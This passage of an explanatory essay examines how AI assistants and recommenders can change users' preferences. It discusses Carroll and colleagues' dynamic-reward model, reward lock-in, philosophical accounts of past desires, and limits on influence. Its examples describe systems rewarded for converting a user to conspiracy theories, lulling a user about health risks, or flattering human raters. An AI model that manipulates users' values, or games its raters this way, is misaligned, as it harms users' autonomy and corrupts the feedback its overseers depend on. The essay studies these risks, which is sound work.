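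In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's sadness when conversations ended rose over the month, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. The rise could be a reaction to the coming loss rather than a steadily growing attachment. To show whether the effect of one conversation lasts, a study can use a group like the 1,506 other people the researchers questioned a month after a single conversation, with no further use in between.

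Recommenders can follow behavior for longer without surveys. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a randomized experiment on a video feed, tracked app use through week 8. But people may use an app less because their tastes have changed or the feed has become worse, so app use can't replace a test in which both groups face the same choice.

To test for a lasting change in our user's case, the provider could give some users short replies and others detailed ones for two months, then give everyone the same mix for another month. If the groups still chose differently at the end, the earlier replies would have caused a change that outlasted them. An 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size in the sycophancy study, would require roughly 400 people per group. A large provider could easily recruit that many, but it would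 learn only the average effect. An average shift of 0.6 could mean that every user moved by 0.6, or that half moved by 1.2 and the rest not at all, so the provider still wouldn't know how far the replies had moved our user.

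## Which of a person's changing preferences to serve

Even an assistant that knew exactly what a user preferred at every moment, and how much of the drift it had caused, would have to decide which of her preferences to act on. Carroll and colleagues begin their 2024 paper on changing reward functions with an example. Alice, who has health problems, asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard this and help her order fast food. Refusing would override what she wants now, but complying would defeat the purpose of her earlier request, which was to guard against later cravings.

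The case is harder if the assistant helped change her mind. Suppose its training rewarded Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly content. She approves of what the assistant did, but she would have been horrified by it when she made her first request.

### When a system can change the values that judge it

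Researchers usually model an AI system's choices as a Markov decision process, which consists of states of the world, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them and call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. The user has a cognitive state θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change both the world s and the user:

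P(s_(t+1), θ_(t+1) | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ, so the same action can score high under a user's current reward function and low under the one she had last year. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous if no policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best under all the reward functions she could come to have. In that case, someone has to choose which reward functions count before anyone can say which policy is best.

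Their main example is Bob, whose recommender can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist. By his original values, each showing is worth −100. By his altered values, each is worth +100. If doing nothing is worth zero to the original Bob, the totals are:

| Times shown | Each judged by Bob's values at the time | All judged by his original values | All judged by his altered values |
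|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 | +200 |
| 3 | +100 | −300 | +300 |
| 10 | +800 | −1,000 | +1,000 |

A system that is scored on Bob's current preferences at each step, and plans three or more steps ahead, scores higher by changing those preferences. The first showing scores −100 under his original preferences, and every later one scores +100 under his new ones. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a simple class of problems with two sets of preferences and an irreversible change between them. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best the system could achieve without it, a system that plans far enough ahead always scores higher by influencing the person.

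Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences solves the problem only if he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories. If he already believes them, the best policy by his initial preferences is to keep showing them to him forever. If he lost interest by chance, the system would convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Refreshing the user model from time to time may not help, because a user whose preferences the system has held in place will express the same ones again.

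The mathematics doesn't determine whether a designer should serve Bob's original preferences or his later ones. The original ones may seem the obvious choice in this story, but the same numbers could describe a man who hates his first piano lesson and comes to love playing, and most people would then side with his later preferences.

### Eight objectives and how they fail

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose:

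| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user as she is at each step | Rewards changing her into someone easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The user as she is at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so converting Bob pays off even in one step |
| Initial reward | The user as she was at the start | Locks in her starting preferences, or makes her later self unhappy |
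| Natural-shifts reward | The user as she would have become without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on natural drift, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each step, with her natural drift left unchanged | Often allows little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The user now, one step ahead | Still favors clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
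| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it, and it can still reward influence |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the user she could become | Often allows only doing nothing |

Several of these failures involve Derek, a character adapted from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves his initial preferences ignores later changes in them, but it can still cause those changes. It pushes Derek into poetry, and he then hates the life and scores each further step at −10.

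ParetoUD allows a policy only if every version of the user would find it at least as good as having no system. Of the policies that pass, it excludes any policy if another would be better for one version of the user and no worse for the rest. ParetoUD protects Bob, since his original self objects to any conversion, but it would also let his original self veto the piano lessons.

Each of the eight objectives either permits unwanted influence or can be too cautious to act. Another objective might still avoid both problems, and Carroll and colleagues conclude only that a straightforward solution may not exist. Their examples assume that the designer already knows every reward function and how actions change it, so better tracking of preferences would not remove the difficulty.

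A DR-MDP scores actions and their results, but it cannot directly score a change from one set of preferences to another. This omission is important for Alice because her first request seems to be partly about such a change. She wanted to avoid burgers, but she also didn't want the final decision to be based on her future cravings. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can represent such preferences only indirectly.

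### What the speed of updating decides

The discount factor γ in a user model affects whose wishes the system serves. With a low γ, the assistant adapts quickly to the user's recent choices. This is welcome if a new job has changed what she wants. But if she got used to short replies because the provider was cutting costs, fast updating leads the assistant to keep replies short, because it treats the effect of its own behavior as a preference to follow.

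A slow system, by contrast, would preserve her earlier taste for detail against the effects of cost-cutting, but it would also keep sending long answers for months after a real change of mind. With a value of γ between the two, the system would adapt to induced drift more slowly than a fast one, but it would also adapt to real changes more slowly, because the discount factor treats both in the same way.

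Following a preference is different from trying to change it. A user model that only updates quickly has no incentive to make the user easier to please, but an assistant trained to satisfy that model over many interactions does. Carroll and colleagues liken recommenders trained for long-term engagement to the real-time objective. They liken the usual training of language models, in which people judge finished responses, to the final-reward objective, because a model can earn reward by persuading or flattering the people judging it.

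Treating the two kinds of drift differently would require estimating how much of the drift the system caused, which is hard to do for one person.

### What a system owes to past preferences

Old feedback may be evidence of what the user wants now, and discounting it accounts for the chance that it is out of date. But a past preference might also deserve weight in its own right, even when the user clearly no longer holds it.

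In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asks whether people have any reason to fulfill desires they no longer have. He notes that some desires hold only on the condition that the person still has them. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises, for example, probably wants to do so only if they still feel like it then. A preference for detailed answers is surely of this kind, so an assistant wrongs nobody if it stops giving detailed answers once the user no longer wants them.

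Other desires are not conditional on the person continuing to have them. Parfit imagines working for fifty years to save Venice, wanting it saved even if he stopped caring, and then losing interest because of a new passion. He also says that from the age of 7 to 24 he most wanted to be a poet, whatever he might want later. He no longer wants to write poems, though he thinks no less of poetry. If past desires counted equally, he would have a strong reason to write poems now, which he expects most people to find hard to believe.

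Parfit argues against the theory that a rational person gives equal weight to all the desires of her life. If she may ignore past desires because she doesn't have them now, it is harder to explain why she must respect future desires, which she doesn't have now either. He also thinks a person can ignore a desire she lost because she changed her mind about what is worth wanting, unless she regards that change as a corruption.

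Alice's first request was clearly unconditional, because she meant it to override her later wishes. The assistant therefore has a reason to treat it differently from a note about answer length. But Parfit's example of the poet shows that a past desire isn't binding just because it is unconditional.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives the past more weight. He compares a person to a corporation whose members are her past, present and future selves, with the present self as chief executive. She should judge each possible outcome by a weighted average of how all these selves value it:

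value of outcome = w₁·U₁(outcome) + w₂·U₂(outcome) + …

Here U₁ is how much the first self values the outcome, w₁ is the weight the present self gives that self, and so on. One of Pettigrew's examples is Blandine, who gave up time with friends for years to become a musician. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and she now wants to study physics. He argues that she may reasonably give her earlier selves some weight, because she owes her place at university partly to their sacrifices. By the same reasoning, if Alice went without fast food for a year and is now healthier, her earlier request still deserves some weight.

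Pettigrew also distinguishes a change of values from temptation. Bill, a lifelong atheist, asks for a priest on his deathbed because he is terrified. Brenda, also an atheist, converts after spending days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, and asks for a priest when she is dying after a car accident. Pettigrew thinks Brenda's values have changed, while Bill still has his old values but fear keeps him from acting on them. If Alice's order is like Bill's request, refusing it serves what she values now as well as what she valued before. It isn't possible to tell from the order alone which case she is in, though a calm request to cancel the rule would be better evidence of a change than a request made during a midnight craving.

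Choosing the weights is the hard part of the proposal. Pettigrew treats some weights as obligations and leaves others to the person, who may never have thought about them. An assistant would also need to compare how strongly the user felt at different times, and the user's choices between two responses don't provide a common scale for that comparison.

### Limiting how far a system may move someone

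*Constructive Alignment* objects that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, because doing nothing always passes its test. The paper accepts that AI systems will influence people and proposes to limit by how much. The limit applies to its measure of induced change, with π as the system's policy and π₀ as the baseline:

gap_t = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

where d is the distance between the two expected values and θ_t now stands for the user's preferences. A policy is acceptable only if the gaps add up to no more than a budget B and no single gap exceeds a limit δ_max.

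Suppose that after eight weeks of short replies, a user's preference for detail differs by 0.6 from what it would have been with detailed replies. If the gap grows evenly, the weekly gaps add up to 2.7 and exceed a budget of 2 in the seventh week. The provider would have to change its replies before then, even if the user was happy with them.

The formulas don't quite achieve the paper's aims. It presents δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits the size of the gap, so a gap of 0.5 counts the same whether it opened overnight or over a year. The running total also counts a lasting change again at every step. If the gap stayed at 0.6, it would use up another 0.6 of the budget each week, even though the user was no longer changing. Because the method compares expected preferences, a system equally likely to push a user in either of two opposite directions could also have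 a gap of zero.

These faults seem fixable, but choosing the baseline is a deeper problem. If the provider used its own short replies as the baseline, the gap would be zero by definition. If it used having no assistant at all, it would have to guess what the user would have read instead. *Constructive Alignment* suggests minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education, where changing what students care about may be part of the job. It also acknowledges that a baseline without intervention is inadequate when a person's existing path involves harm such as addiction. Staying close to that path would preserve the addiction. The limit was supposed to avoid judging which changes are good for people, but whoever sets the baseline has to make that judgment.

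### Asking whether the user approves

An alternative is to let the user judge. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed such a test for nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented without removing any options. According to Pettigrew's *Nudging for changing selves* (2022), a nudge is legitimate under this test if the person would be glad of it afterwards, given time to reflect, all the relevant evidence and no errors of reasoning.

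The main objection is that influencing someone can cause them to approve of the influence. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a person without children values that life at 12 and being a parent at 8. After adopting a child, he would value being a parent at 128 and the childless life at 4. If the government nudged him into adopting, he would be glad of it, but only because the nudge had changed his values. The user who got used to short replies would likewise sincerely tell the provider that they suit her, but her answer would be little evidence of whether the provider should have changed her taste.

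The same objection applies to the reflective endorsement requirement in *Constructive Alignment*, because it judges the whole course of events by the user's final preferences. The paper's limit on influence would have to stop a system from manufacturing that endorsement.

Asking for a person's approval both before and after a change is a stricter test. It would rule out Bob's conversion, and probably the shortened replies, since few people would agree in advance to have their tastes changed to save a company money. But Pettigrew shows that even this test can approve a bad change. Another person values being a parent at 128 and remaining childless at 120. If he adopts, the values fall to 12 and 8. He prefers parenthood both before and after, but by his own valuation he would have been far better off remaining childless (120) than adopting (12). An assistant that learned only from comparisons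 would miss this, because his preference between the two options stays the same while the value he places on both falls sharply.

Pettigrew solves this by applying the test to the weighted averages. If the person gives his present self three times the weight of his future self, adopting scores 38 and not adopting scores 12 in the first example. In the second, adopting scores 99 and not adopting scores 120. The test therefore allows the first nudge and forbids the second.

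The first result depends heavily on how intense the new preference is. At an intensity of 128, the future self needs a weight of only about 3.4 percent to make adopting the better choice. A system judged this way could overcome almost any initial objection by creating a strong enough preference. Pettigrew would still object if the person had not settled on his weights and would have chosen weights that favored staying childless. A government that nudged him anyway would be shaping his goals, and Pettigrew suggests that the same worry may apply to anyone with great power over a person's life. The provider of an assistant that someone consults every day could plausibly have such power.

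Approval in advance is also a weak guide when a person can't fully know what she is agreeing to. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, describes experiences that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Her example is an offer to become a vampire. Your vampire friends all recommend it, but you can't know what it is like until you are one, and becoming one may have distorted their judgment. Having a child can present a similar problem.

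Paul and Sunstein conclude in *As Judged by Themselves* (2025) that the test of approval gives no unique answer for such choices, because people might be happy either way. Asking the user what kind of person she wants to be may not help either, because her preferences about her own preferences can also change, as *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) points out. These arguments are much weaker for the length of an answer, which a user can try in a minute and reject.

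Another approach is to judge a change by how it came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in moral preferences, which an AI should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. A change would be legitimate if it reflected well-formed preferences, but might not be if the person had stopped considering all the information. *Constructive Alignment* has a related rule that a system must not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind a user's preferences. Bob's conversion would presumably break this rule, as would soothing Alice by making her underestimate the risks to her health. Helping her order a burger when she understands those risks would not. Neither test clearly rules out the shortened replies, since a person can get used to something without forming a false belief and may not deliberate about it at all.

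An assistant can reasonably default to the answer length the user currently requests, because mistakes are usually easy to reverse. It should still offer a detailed answer now and then, so that the user can notice if she misses the detail, and it should include safety warnings whatever length she prefers.

When Alice makes her rule, the assistant could ask how she wants to be able to cancel it, for example only after a day's wait. She would then set the terms in advance but could still change her mind later. A day's wait would help her resist a craving, but it would do little if the assistant had spent months persuading her that the rule was unnecessary.
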